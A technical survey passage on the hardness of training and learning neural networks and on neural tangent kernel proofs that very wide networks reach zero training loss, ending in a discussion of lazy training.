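Blum and Rivest translate a known NP-complete problem, set splitting, into this form. Given d objects and a list of groups of them, the task is to divide the objects into two sets so that neither set contains a whole group. For each object, they create a negative example with a single 1 in that object's position. For each group, they create a positive example with 1s in its members' positions. The origin is also a positive example. With three objects and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative examples are 100, 010 and 001, and the positive ones are 000, 110 and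 011.

If one plane cuts off both 100 and 010 from the origin, each of the first two weights is negative enough to push the neuron's sum below its threshold. At 110 the two weights add up, so the plane also cuts off 110, which is a positive example. In general, a plane that cuts off every member of a group also cuts off that group's positive example, so two planes that classify all the examples correctly give a valid split. Here one plane can cut off 010 and the other 100 and 001, which gives the split {2} and {1, 3}. Conversely, every valid split yields two suitable planes. Six extra examples in three new dimensions force the output neuron to behave like AND.

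The hard part is deciding which neuron should reject which negative example. After that, the weights can be found quickly by linear programming. But d negative examples can be assigned to two neurons in 2^d ways. A training method that found a fit in polynomial time whenever one existed could be used to solve set splitting, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. Settling for an approximate fit does not generally help. Blum and Rivest cite an earlier result by Judd that, for a family of less regular networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network can get even two-thirds of the examples right.

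With real-valued weights, the problem can be harder still. The existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ) is the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that training is complete for this class, but its hard cases rely on specially designed patterns of connections. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves the same for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, two inputs and two outputs, when the fit must be exact.

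In the proof, the training examples fix the network's piecewise linear function almost everywhere and leave only the slopes of certain pieces free. Each free slope represents a variable. Where several of these pieces overlap, one more example forces a linear equation between their slopes. Encoding products requires the second output. Because the two outputs share hidden neurons, they bend along the same lines, so a set of examples can force two slopes to satisfy XY = 1. Sums and inverses are enough to encode any system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Some of the resulting datasets contain only rational numbers but can't be fitted exactly without irrational weights.

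The step from NP to ∃ℝ matters less in practice than it may seem, because computers do not store irrational weights. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *Why ReLU?* that training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete when the weights are restricted to a polynomial number of bits.

### Why wide networks escape

These theorems pair small networks with data chosen to be hard for them. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can fit any labels, as long as no input appears with two different labels.

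With n hidden neurons, we can find weights that fit n distinct inputs in polynomial time, without a search. We choose a direction along which the inputs have different coordinates t₁ < t₂ < … < t_n. The j-th neuron outputs max(t − b_j, 0), where t is the input's coordinate, b₁ < t₁, and each later b_j lies between t_{j−1} and t_j. This neuron is zero on the first j − 1 examples and positive on the j-th. We can therefore choose the first output weight to fit the first example, the second to fit the second without disturbing the first, and so on. Gradient descent works differently, but complexity theory does not rule out a proof that it also succeeds at such widths.

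Enlarging a network can make training easier long before its width reaches n. Blum and Rivest show that training a version of their network whose output neuron computes XOR is NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. But a single threshold neuron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any dataset that this network can, and linear programming finds its weights. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, prove a similar result for ReLU networks: any architecture of fixed size can be converted into another of the same depth that can represent at least as many functions and can be trained to the optimum in polynomial time. But finding the smallest adequate network is still hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that minimising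 the number of neurons is itself NP-hard.

### Predicting new examples

Extra width does not help in the same way with expected loss. In the standard setting, the inputs come from a fixed distribution, often a standard Gaussian, and an unknown small network (the target) labels them without noise. The learner sees polynomially many examples and must return a function with low expected loss. It may return any function, including a network far wider than the target, so lower bounds in this setting also apply to over-parameterised networks.

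This freedom also makes lower bounds harder to prove. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, explain that the usual reductions from NP-hard problems do not work here, so researchers instead assume that some cryptographic or average-case problem is hard. Daniely and Vardi use a generator that starts from a secret string of random bits. Each output bit is a fixed, simple function of a few secret bits, whose positions are random and publicly known. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the outputs from coin tosses.

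This becomes a learning problem if the list of positions is the input and the output bit is the label. A small network can compute the label by storing the secret bits in its weights. A learner that predicted new labels better than chance would distinguish the outputs from coin tosses, which nobody can predict. Daniely and Vardi conclude that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn on some input distributions, even if the number of hidden neurons grows arbitrarily slowly with d.

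The hardness argument extends to Gaussian inputs, even though they seem much easier, because their signs are random bits that a network can use as its input. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't compute a sign exactly near zero. Daniely and Vardi therefore subtract a penalty that makes the output zero whenever some coordinate is too close to zero. Anyone with examples of the original problem can then attach random magnitudes to the bits, compute the modified labels and pass the result to a learner for Gaussian inputs. If that learner succeeded, it would break the generator.

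This construction needs three layers of ReLUs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number to two. The proof assumes that no quasipolynomial-time algorithm solves learning with rounding, a problem that several proposed encryption schemes are based on.

### Statistical queries

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound that needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only algorithms that learn through statistical queries. For each query, the learner submits a tolerance τ and a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. It receives a number within τ of the average of φ over the data distribution, and never sees an individual example. Answering one query from data generally takes at least about 1/τ² examples, according to *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index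 Models* (2025). The gradient of the expected loss is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with gradients of limited accuracy is a statistical query algorithm.

The parity function shows how such a lower bound works. Suppose the label is +1 if an even number of bits in some unknown subset of the d input bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. There are 2^d possible subsets, and under uniformly random inputs the parities of any two are uncorrelated. Each subset would shift the answer to a given query by some amount, and because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these amounts add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² subsets can therefore shift the answer by more than τ, and for the rest the learner may receive the same number. With d = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query tests at most a million of about 10³⁰ subsets, so a learner may need more than 10²⁴ queries.

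Chen and colleagues extend this to Gaussian inputs. To learn polynomial-size networks with two hidden layers to a small enough expected loss, a statistical-query algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial. Algorithms outside this class may do better. For example, Gaussian elimination recovers a parity from slightly more than d noise-free examples, because each example is a linear equation in the unknown subset. Daniely and Vardi also note that the statistical-query definition does not cover stochastic gradient descent that processes examples one at a time. The cryptographic lower bounds do cover it if it runs in polynomial time.

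### Where the boundary lies in 2026

For targets with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, whether hardness theorems rule out a general guarantee depends on details such as signs, biases and noise. Gradient descent on the squared loss uses the labels only through averages of y·g(x), known as correlational queries. Chen and colleagues cite two 2020 papers which prove that algorithms limited to such queries cannot learn these networks in polynomial time in general, even without noise. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves a hardness result for all polynomial-time algorithms when the labels have a small amount of Gaussian noise. If even quantum computers cannot efficiently approximate the shortest vector in a lattice, then no such algorithm can do even slightly better than always predicting the average label.

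The main recent advance is an algorithm that learns any network with positive output weights and no biases in time polynomial in the network's width, the input dimension and the inverse of the error. It appears in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026). *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gave much the same result at about the same time.

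Diakonikolas and colleagues use averages of the labels to test whether a candidate direction v is close to some hidden neuron's weight vector. For any even number p, one such average equals Σ β_i cos^p θ_i, where β_i is the output weight of neuron i and θ_i is the angle between its weight vector and v. When p is large, a term is tiny unless v is nearly parallel to that neuron's vector. If the output weights are all positive, the terms can't cancel, so the sum is large only when v is close to some neuron's vector, and a small sum rules out any nearby neuron with a substantial output weight. If the output weights have mixed signs, the terms can cancel, and the sum may be small even when v is close to a neuron's vector. The algorithm repeatedly refines and tests its candidates and then fits their coefficients by regression, so its success does not show that ordinary joint training would succeed.

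| Target network (Gaussian inputs) | Learnable in polynomial time? |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, positive output weights, no biases | Yes (Diakonikolas and colleagues; Zheng) |
| One hidden layer, mixed signs, no biases, no noise | Open in general; impossible with correlational queries alone |
| One hidden layer, mixed signs, biases, small Gaussian noise | No, if lattice problems are hard (Li and colleagues) |
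| Two hidden layers, no noise | No, if learning with rounding is hard (Chen and colleagues) |

These hardness results don't conflict with the success of deep learning. A wide network can fit the output of a cryptographic generator, just as it can fit random labels, without being able to predict new labels. The lower bounds show that some small networks compute functions that no algorithm can learn efficiently, but not that these include the functions people want to learn, such as those that recognise objects in photographs.

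### Which assumptions a positive theorem needs

A theorem that guarantees zero training loss in polynomial time must assume something about the width or the data. If the network is wide enough compared with n, the theorem can allow any consistent labels. For small networks, it must assume data that excludes the hard cases, unless P = NP. A theorem about gradient descent also needs an assumption about the initialisation, because even wide networks have spurious minima and saddles where training can get stuck. A better initialisation can't avoid the hardness results, since the time taken to find it counts as part of the algorithm's running time. A theorem that guarantees only eventual convergence, with no bound on the time, does not conflict with the hardness results.

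A theorem that guarantees low expected loss must restrict both the target and the inputs. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives evidence that neither restriction alone is enough for gradient-based methods. Every target in a certain class of well-behaved functions is hard to learn under some input distributions, and some simple targets are hard to learn even when the inputs are well behaved.

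More specific assumptions do not rule out hardness either. Daniely and Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) proves that most networks with randomly drawn weights are hard to learn if an adversary can choose the inputs. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that learning can remain hard when the inputs lie on a manifold, a curved surface that may have far fewer dimensions than the input space. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) summarises a result showing that networks of depth three can be hard to learn even with Gaussian inputs and full-rank weight matrices.

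A favourable loss landscape can't replace an assumption about the target either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which generalise deep linear networks by combining inputs through products arranged in a tree. These networks can represent parity, so gradient descent cannot learn all their targets in polynomial time. Yet for every target they can represent, each local minimum of the expected loss is global if its weights have the smallest norm among those computing the same function. For parity, the obstacle may instead be a saddle near the half-learned solution. This saddle becomes flatter as the number of inputs grows, much as the saddle at the origin becomes flatter when a chain of weights gets deeper.

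The same limit applies to Chizat and Bach's theorem, which allows very general targets but gives no convergence rate or sufficient width. If learning with rounding is hard, no version of the theorem can guarantee low expected loss for every small target network with only polynomially many neurons, examples and steps.

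## How does the neural tangent kernel prove that very wide networks reach zero training loss?

The hardness theorems do not rule out a guarantee that covers every labelling if the network has enough neurons compared with the number of training examples. Several groups proved such guarantees in 2018. Their proofs start from the residual equation dr/dt = −K(t) r, under which the training loss falls to zero exponentially if the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel K stays above a positive constant. In most networks, K changes during training in ways that are hard to follow, but it barely changes if the network is very wide and its layers are suitably scaled.

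### Infinitely wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks whose weights all start as independent standard Gaussians. Each layer divides its sum over the m neurons below it by √m, so the sums stay of order one however wide the network is. This convention is now called NTK scaling. Jacot and colleagues worked out how the tangent kernel behaves as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity.

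At initialisation, the kernel stops being random. Its entries come from averages over neurons, and by the law of large numbers these averages converge to values that depend only on the two inputs, σ and the depth. The limit is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and it follows from a recursion over the layers. Leaving out biases and constant factors, start with Σ₁(x, x′) = Θ₁(x, x′) = x·x′. For each further layer, let u and v be Gaussian numbers with mean zero, variances Σ_k(x, x) and Σ_k(x′, x′), and covariance Σ_k(x, x′). Then

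Σ_{k+1}(x, x′) = E[σ(u)σ(v)],

Θ_{k+1}(x, x′) = Θ_k(x, x′) · E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] + Σ_{k+1}(x, x′),

and Θ_L is the NTK of a network with L layers. The last term comes from training the top layer, and the product comes from training the layers below it.

The kernel also keeps this value during training. As the width grows, each neuron's activation changes less, but the many small changes together still change the output enough to fit the labels.

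Let K∞ be the matrix of NTK values on the training inputs, and k(x) the vector of NTK values between a new input x and each training input. Because the kernel is constant, r(t) = e^{−K∞t} r(0). The output at x changes at the rate −k(x)ᵀr(t), so if K∞ is invertible, training ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K∞⁻¹ r(0),

where f₀ is the function that the network computes at the start. If f₀ is zero, then r(0) = −y and the formula becomes k(x)ᵀK∞⁻¹y. This is kernel regression, a classical method that predicts a label from the similarity between the new input and the training inputs. If f₀ is not zero, the prediction also contains a random term left over from the initialisation, which vanishes on the training inputs.

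The eigenvalues of K∞ set the decay rates and can differ greatly. On 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues of the normalised kernel were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the error along the first eigenvector decays about 42 times as fast as along the second. They also trained four-layer networks on a small artificial problem. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the kernel had grown noticeably at width 500 but was almost unchanged at width 10,000.

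The theorem behind this limit fixes a training time and then lets the widths go to infinity, one layer after another, so it does not prove that any finite network reaches zero loss. A network of a given width might follow the limit for a while and then drift away from it before its loss is small. A convergence proof has to control the kernel of a finite network at all training times.

### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

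Du and colleagues gave such a proof for the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(w_r·x, 0),

where the sum runs over m neurons. Each weight vector w_r starts as a standard Gaussian, and each output weight a_r is a random sign that stays fixed. The inputs have length one. The gradient of f(x) with respect to w_r is a_r x/√m if neuron r is active on x, and zero otherwise. The tangent kernel is therefore

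K_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (the fraction of neurons that are active on both x_i and x_j).

A random neuron is active on both of two inputs separated by an angle θ with probability (π − θ)/(2π), so the entry converges to cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π) as m grows. If training also updates the output weights, the kernel has an additional term, the average product of the two inputs' features, which converges to (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π). These two limits sum to Θ₂ from the recursion above.

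Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of K∞ when only the hidden layer is trained. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ > 0 whenever no two inputs are parallel. If λ₀ were zero, there would be coefficients c_i, not all zero, such that for almost every weight vector w, the sum of c_i x_i over the inputs that activate a neuron with weights w is zero. Since no other input shares the plane perpendicular to a given input x_j, w can cross that plane at a point where only x_j switches between active and inactive. The crossing changes the sum by c_j x_j, but the sum is zero on both sides, so c_j must be zero. The same argument applies to every input, which contradicts the assumption that the coefficients are not all zero.

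λ₀ shrinks as the inputs get closer together. For two inputs at a right angle, λ₀ is ½. At 10° it is about 0.035, and at 1° it is about 0.003. Zou and Gu (2019) prove in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* that λ₀ is at least a constant times φ/n² if all inputs are at least a distance φ apart and share one constant coordinate.

### The proof at finite width

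The proof has to show that the kernel starts close to K∞ and stays close. Showing that it starts close is easier. Each entry of K(0) is an average of m independent terms, so it typically differs from its limit by about 1/√m. A width of order (n²/λ₀²) log n is enough for the smallest eigenvalue of K(0) to be at least ¾λ₀ with high probability.

Next, suppose that no neuron has moved farther than R. The weights affect the kernel only by determining which neurons are active on which inputs. Neuron r can have switched on or off on input x_i only if |w_r(0)·x_i| < R. This inner product is a standard Gaussian, so the probability of this is at most about 0.8R. Each entry of K involves two inputs, so it changes by at most about 1.6R on average, and the changes across all n² entries add up to at most about 1.6n²R on average. If R is a small enough multiple of λ₀/n², the smallest eigenvalue stays above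 λ₀/2 with high probability.

As long as it does, the residual equation gives ‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^{−λ₀t/2} ‖r(0)‖. This in turn limits how far the neurons can move. Each neuron moves at a speed of at most (1/√m) Σ|r_i|, which is at most √(n/m) ‖r(t)‖. Integrating over all time gives a total distance of at most

2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ₀√m).

With bounded labels, ‖r(0)‖ is typically of order √n, so each neuron's weights move a distance of order n/(λ₀√m). This distance shrinks as the width m grows, while the permitted distance R does not depend on m.

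The proof works if the bound on how far each neuron travels is smaller than R. Suppose some neuron did reach distance R from its start, and consider the first time this happened. Until then, every neuron was within R of its start, so the kernel stayed close enough to its initial value for the residual to shrink exponentially, and every neuron had therefore travelled less than R. This is a contradiction, so no neuron ever reaches distance R. The bound is of order n/(λ₀√m) and R is a small multiple of λ₀/n², so the proof requires a width m of order n⁶/λ₀⁴.

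Du and colleagues extend the gradient-flow result to gradient descent with a step size of order λ₀/n², treating the contribution of neurons that switch on or off within a step as a small error. They also extend it, still under gradient flow, to joint training of both layers at nearly the same width. Training the output weights adds a term with no negative eigenvalues to the kernel, and these weights also stay close to their starting values.

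For n = 1000 training examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. The eigenvalue λ₀ is at most ½, because the diagonal entries of K∞ are all ½. For 1000 random inputs in 1000 dimensions it is about ¼, which makes n⁶/λ₀⁴ about 3 × 10²⁰ neurons, or 3 × 10²³ weights. The full bound also includes a constant and a factor of 1/δ³, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, so allowing a 1% chance of failure multiplies the width by another million. By contrast, a single neuron in this network has 1000 weights, as many as there are training examples.

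Du and colleagues trained networks of practical widths on data of this kind, with random labels. The wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched on or off, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller. The proof therefore describes the trend correctly, but the width it requires is a worst-case estimate and a poor guide to how wide a network needs to be.

### A PL inequality in a ball

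Liu and colleagues restate the argument without tracking individual neurons. They show that a wide network satisfies the PL inequality in a ball around the initialisation that is large enough to contain the whole training path. This version needs a smooth σ because it relies on second derivatives.

Suppose that throughout a ball of radius R, the second derivatives of each output f(x_i; w) with respect to the weights form a matrix of norm at most ε. Then each row of the Jacobian J changes by at most εR within the ball, and J as a whole changes by at most √n εR. The smallest singular value of J is √λ, and it can't fall by more than J changes. So everywhere in the ball,

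√λ(w) ≥ √λ(0) − √n εR,

where λ(0) is the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start. If √n εR is at most half of √λ(0), the PL inequality holds in the ball with μ = λ(0)/4. Gradient flow then travels a distance of at most ‖r(0)‖/√μ = 2‖r(0)‖/√λ(0). Taking this as the radius, the argument works if

4√n ε ‖r(0)‖ ≤ λ(0).

Width helps because it makes ε small. If the two-layer network above uses a smooth σ instead of the ReLU, ε is at most s/√m, where s is the largest value of |σ″|. The condition becomes m ≥ 16 s² n ‖r(0)‖²/λ(0)², which is of order n²/λ(0)². For n = 1000, ‖r(0)‖² = 1000, λ(0) = ¼ and s = 1, it requires about 260 million neurons. Liu and colleagues prove that ε also shrinks like 1/√m in deeper networks, up to logarithmic factors, although the constants grow quickly with depth and the radius of the ball.

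Wide networks still have saddles and spurious minima, but these lie outside the ball. The ball also depends on the training set. Adding examples can only lower the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel, so the guarantee weakens as n grows and does not extend to the expected loss. It therefore doesn't conflict with Safran and colleagues' result that the PL inequality can fail arbitrarily close to a global minimum of the expected loss. Wang also notes that training converges more slowly than exponentially in some settings, which a PL inequality with a single constant cannot describe.

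### Reducing the width of two-layer networks

The factor √n in this argument is larger than necessary when the inputs point in many different directions. The largest singular value of the input matrix can replace it, and for n ≥ d random inputs of length one, that value is only of order √(n/d). The required width then falls to order n²/d, so the hidden layer needs about n² weights. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) proves that, for a smooth σ, gradient descent fits any labels once the number of weights exceeds n² by a factor that depends on the inputs. The bound for ReLU networks is slightly worse.

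For ReLU networks with arbitrary inputs, the bound has also fallen a long way. Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, trace it from n⁶/λ₀⁴ to n⁴/λ₀⁴, which Song and Yang proved in 2019, and then to their own n²/λ₀². (*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) credits Song and Yang with n², but Munteanu and colleagues explain that this holds only under extra conditions, including well-spread inputs.)

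These powers depend on how the proof bounds the change in the kernel. Du and colleagues bound the average change by adding up all n² entries, which allows each neuron to move by about λ₀/n². But if every entry changes by at most a multiple of R, the maximum distance a neuron moves, then the norm of the whole change is only of order nR, so each neuron may move by about λ₀/n. Requiring n/(λ₀√m) to be smaller than λ₀/n gives a width m of order n⁴/λ₀⁴.

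Munteanu and colleagues reduce how far each neuron moves during training. They create the neurons in pairs with identical weight vectors and opposite output signs, so the network's initial output is zero. This lets them drop the factor 1/√m from the network's definition. Without the factor, the kernel is m times as large and the residual decays m times as fast, while each neuron's speed grows only by a factor of √m. Each neuron therefore travels a distance of order n/(λ₀m), and the proof works at a width of order n²/λ₀². In an ordinary random network, dropping the factor would not help, because the initial output would grow by a factor of √m and cancel the gain.

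For 1000 random inputs with λ₀ = ¼, n²/λ₀² is 16 million. Munteanu and colleagues also note that fitting n arbitrary examples requires at least order n neurons in the worst case, so the bound's dependence on n cannot improve much further.

Some theorems for classification with the logistic loss assume that a certain kind of predictor built from the NTK separates the two classes by a margin γ. For a fixed γ, the width they require grows only logarithmically with n. Ji and Telgarsky proved that a width of order γ⁻⁸ log n suffices, and Munteanu and colleagues reduced this to γ⁻² log n. But γ can depend on n. For random labels it is at most of order 1/√n, so γ⁻² is at least of order n. These theorems improve on the earlier ones when the labels follow a pattern that lets the NTK predictor separate the classes by a large margin.

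### Deep networks

Two proofs for deep networks appeared in November 2018. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) treats a network with a smooth activation σ and trains all its layers. The tangent kernel is a sum with one term per layer, and the proof uses only the term for the last hidden layer's weights. It shows that this term stays close to a fixed matrix with smallest eigenvalue λ > 0.

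For fully connected networks, the proof requires a width of order n⁴/λ⁴ times a factor exponential in the depth L, because each layer can multiply an error from the layer below by a constant. A residual network avoids the exponential factor because each layer adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it. If each correction is of order 1/L, an error grows by a factor of about 1 + c/L per layer, for some constant c, and so by at most a constant factor over all L layers. The required width is then of order n⁴L², apart from factors that depend on the data.

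Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, also avoid the exponential factor for fully connected ReLU networks. A random ReLU layer with suitably scaled weights preserves the length of a typical vector, but it can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2. Multiplying this worst case over L layers gives 2^L. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead bound the product of the layers directly and find that it stretches no vector by more than order √L. They then show that this bound still holds after any small change to the weights, even one that depends on the initial weights, as the changes made by training do.

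The central estimate of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song is essentially a local PL inequality: within a small ball around the initialisation, the squared gradient norm is at least a positive constant times the training loss. The usual descent argument doesn't apply because the ReLU has kinks, so they prove a weaker form of smoothness and use that instead. Their theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, convolutional and residual networks, and losses other than the squared loss. The main proof trains only the hidden layers, but the result extends to training all layers jointly. Zou and co-workers proved a related result for deep ReLU networks at about the same time, focusing on classification losses. According to Du, Lee and colleagues, the proof by Zou and co-workers also trains only some of the layers.

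The two November papers disagreed about whether residual networks have an advantage over fully connected ones. Du, Lee and colleagues argued that they do because they avoid the exponential factor. Allen-Zhu and colleagues replied that with ReLU, both architectures need only polynomial width. They also objected that λ in Du, Lee and colleagues' theorem is the eigenvalue of a complicated recursive matrix and might be extremely small. Du, Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the exponential factor may come from their analysis, not from fully connected networks themselves.

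The ReLU result required the width to grow as a very high power of n. Zou and Gu reduced that power by using a better lower bound on the gradient and a smaller estimate of the training path's length. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Theorem | Network | Required width | Power of n alone, for n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU, paired neurons | n²/λ₀² | 10⁶ |
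| Du, Lee and colleagues | L layers, smooth σ | 2^{O(L)} n⁴/λ⁴ | 10¹² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | L layers, ReLU | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 10⁷² |
| Zou and Gu | L layers, ReLU | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | 10²⁴ |

The rows are not directly comparable, because λ₀ can shrink as n grows. With Zou and Gu's lower bound for λ₀, n⁶/λ₀⁴ becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴, and n²/λ₀² becomes n⁶/φ².

Later work showed that not every layer has to be wide. Nguyen and Mondelli proved convergence for deep networks with one wide layer followed by progressively narrower ones, and *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* describes their requirement as growing more slowly than n². *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) proves convergence at widths linear in n for deep ReLU networks, given a suitable initialisation. In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*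 (2022), Bombari, Amani and Mondelli proved that, under assumptions on the distribution of the inputs, the tangent kernel of a deep network has a well-behaved smallest eigenvalue once the number of weights is roughly n. They used this to derive a guarantee for gradient descent. The layers can then have as few as about √n neurons, or 32 for n = 1000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019) proved in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* that a width polynomial in log n suffices for classification with deep ReLU networks, under assumptions on the data like those of Ji and Telgarsky.

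The argument fails for networks whose depth is comparable to their width. Its first step requires the kernel to start close to a fixed limit, but the kernel's random variation at initialisation grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (Zheng, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites this result from Hanin and Nica.

### Recent bounds

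Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the method to new settings instead of lowering the powers of n. In reviewing earlier work, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) and Zheng, Wang and Yang still list results first posted in 2019 as the main reductions in width. *Optimal Rates* also repeats Xu and Zhu's criticism that proofs for deep networks, such as that of Du, Lee and colleagues, are loose because they use only one layer's contribution to the kernel.

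Some recent width conditions have explicit constants, so one can check them for a given problem. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) gives such a condition for networks that learn to satisfy differential equations. Apart from a smaller term that ensures a good initialization, the width must be at least about 634 B² Λ ‖r(0)‖²/λ₀³, where Λ bounds the largest eigenvalue of the kernel and B measures how quickly each neuron's gradient can change. Like the ball argument above, the proof controls J instead of K, which reduces the required width by a factor of order 1/λ₀.

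In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) keep the kernel well conditioned without confining the weights to a small ball. They train with gradient flow plus Gaussian noise and a penalty on large weights. They choose the penalty so that the distribution of the weights can never become too different from the initial one. An event that is extremely unlikely at initialization therefore stays unlikely throughout training. In a wide network, a badly conditioned kernel is such an event, so the kernel probably stays well conditioned even if the weights move far from their initial values.

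For a fixed depth and a smooth, bounded σ, the theorem of Tsipory and colleagues requires a width of at least order n²/λ₁², up to logarithms, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix of inner products between first-layer features. The training loss, averaged over the noise and the initialisation, then falls exponentially to a positive floor. Lowering the floor requires less noise, which in turn requires a wider network. For shallow networks, they also prove that the loss converges to zero if the noise is eventually switched off. In their experiments, J moved away from its initial value, so their method does not seem to force the network to behave like a linear model.

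### What the proofs assume

Most of these theorems use the squared loss, for which the residual equation is simplest. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cover other losses, but some of the guarantees are weaker. For a general convex loss, their bound on the number of steps needed to come within ε of the minimum grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, they guarantee that the network ends up classifying every training example correctly.

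Du and colleagues use a very small step size of order λ₀/n², which is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for n = 1000 and λ₀ = ¼, ignoring constants. The limiting linear model would converge with any step below 4/n, or 0.004, because the largest eigenvalue of K∞ is at most n/2. Neither bound covers training at the edge of stability. Convergence is even harder to prove for stochastic gradient descent. For deep ReLU networks, the width Zou and Gu require rises from order n⁸ to order n¹⁷ when each step uses a small batch of fixed size.

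The inputs must be distinct, and in practice well separated. One pair of inputs 1° apart is enough to push λ₀ below 0.003, because adding examples never raises the smallest eigenvalue. The factor 1/λ₀⁴ in the first bound is then more than 10¹⁰, even if the two inputs have the same label and every other input is far away. This factor doesn't depend on the labels because the proofs cover all labellings, including those that give the two inputs very different labels.

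None of these convergence theorems bounds the loss on new data, which Du, Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. The guaranteed rate for the squared loss depends on λ₀, which is the same for true labels and random ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues observe that networks in this regime should generalise at least as well as their NTK, so the question becomes how well kernel regression with the NTK generalises. Its prediction for a new input depends on the training labels and on the NTK values between that input and the training inputs. The architecture and the distribution of the starting weights determine those values before training begins, so the labels do not affect them.

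## When does a model stay close to its initialisation?

The convergence proofs for wide networks rely on the weights hardly moving, which they ensure by making the network wide. In December 2018, a month after the two proofs for deep networks, Chizat and Bach argued in *A Note on Lazy Training in Supervised Differentiable Programming* that width is not the underlying cause. They named the behaviour lazy training and traced it to a choice of scale that the earlier papers had made without drawing attention to it. The version published in 2019, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, was written with Edouard Oyallon and adds a new criterion and two theorems.

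Their argument applies to any model that is differentiable in its weights, whether or not it is a neural network. Near the initial weights w₀, such a model has a first-order Taylor expansion, the linearised model:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

The linearised model is usually still nonlinear in the input x, but it is linear in the weights, so its tangent kernel is constant and its squared loss is convex. Training is lazy if the model stays close to its linearised model throughout training. Gradient descent then performs kernel regression with the tangent kernel at initialisation.

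### Comparing two rates of change

Let h(w) be the vector of the model's outputs on the n training inputs, y the vector of labels, J the matrix of first derivatives of h, and D²h its second derivative. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach consider a single gradient step of size η from w₀. The step lowers the loss by about η‖∇ℓ‖², which is a fraction η‖∇ℓ‖²/ℓ of its value. The same step changes J by at most about η‖∇ℓ‖·‖D²h‖, which is a fraction η‖∇ℓ‖·‖D²h‖/‖J‖ of its size. If the first fraction is much larger than the second, the loss can fall a long way before J changes noticeably. This happens when

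‖∇ℓ‖/ℓ ≫ ‖D²h‖/‖J‖.

For the squared loss, ∇ℓ = Jᵀr and ℓ = ½‖r‖². Approximating ‖Jᵀr‖ by ‖J‖·‖r‖ and dropping a factor of 2 gives the criterion

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖J(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

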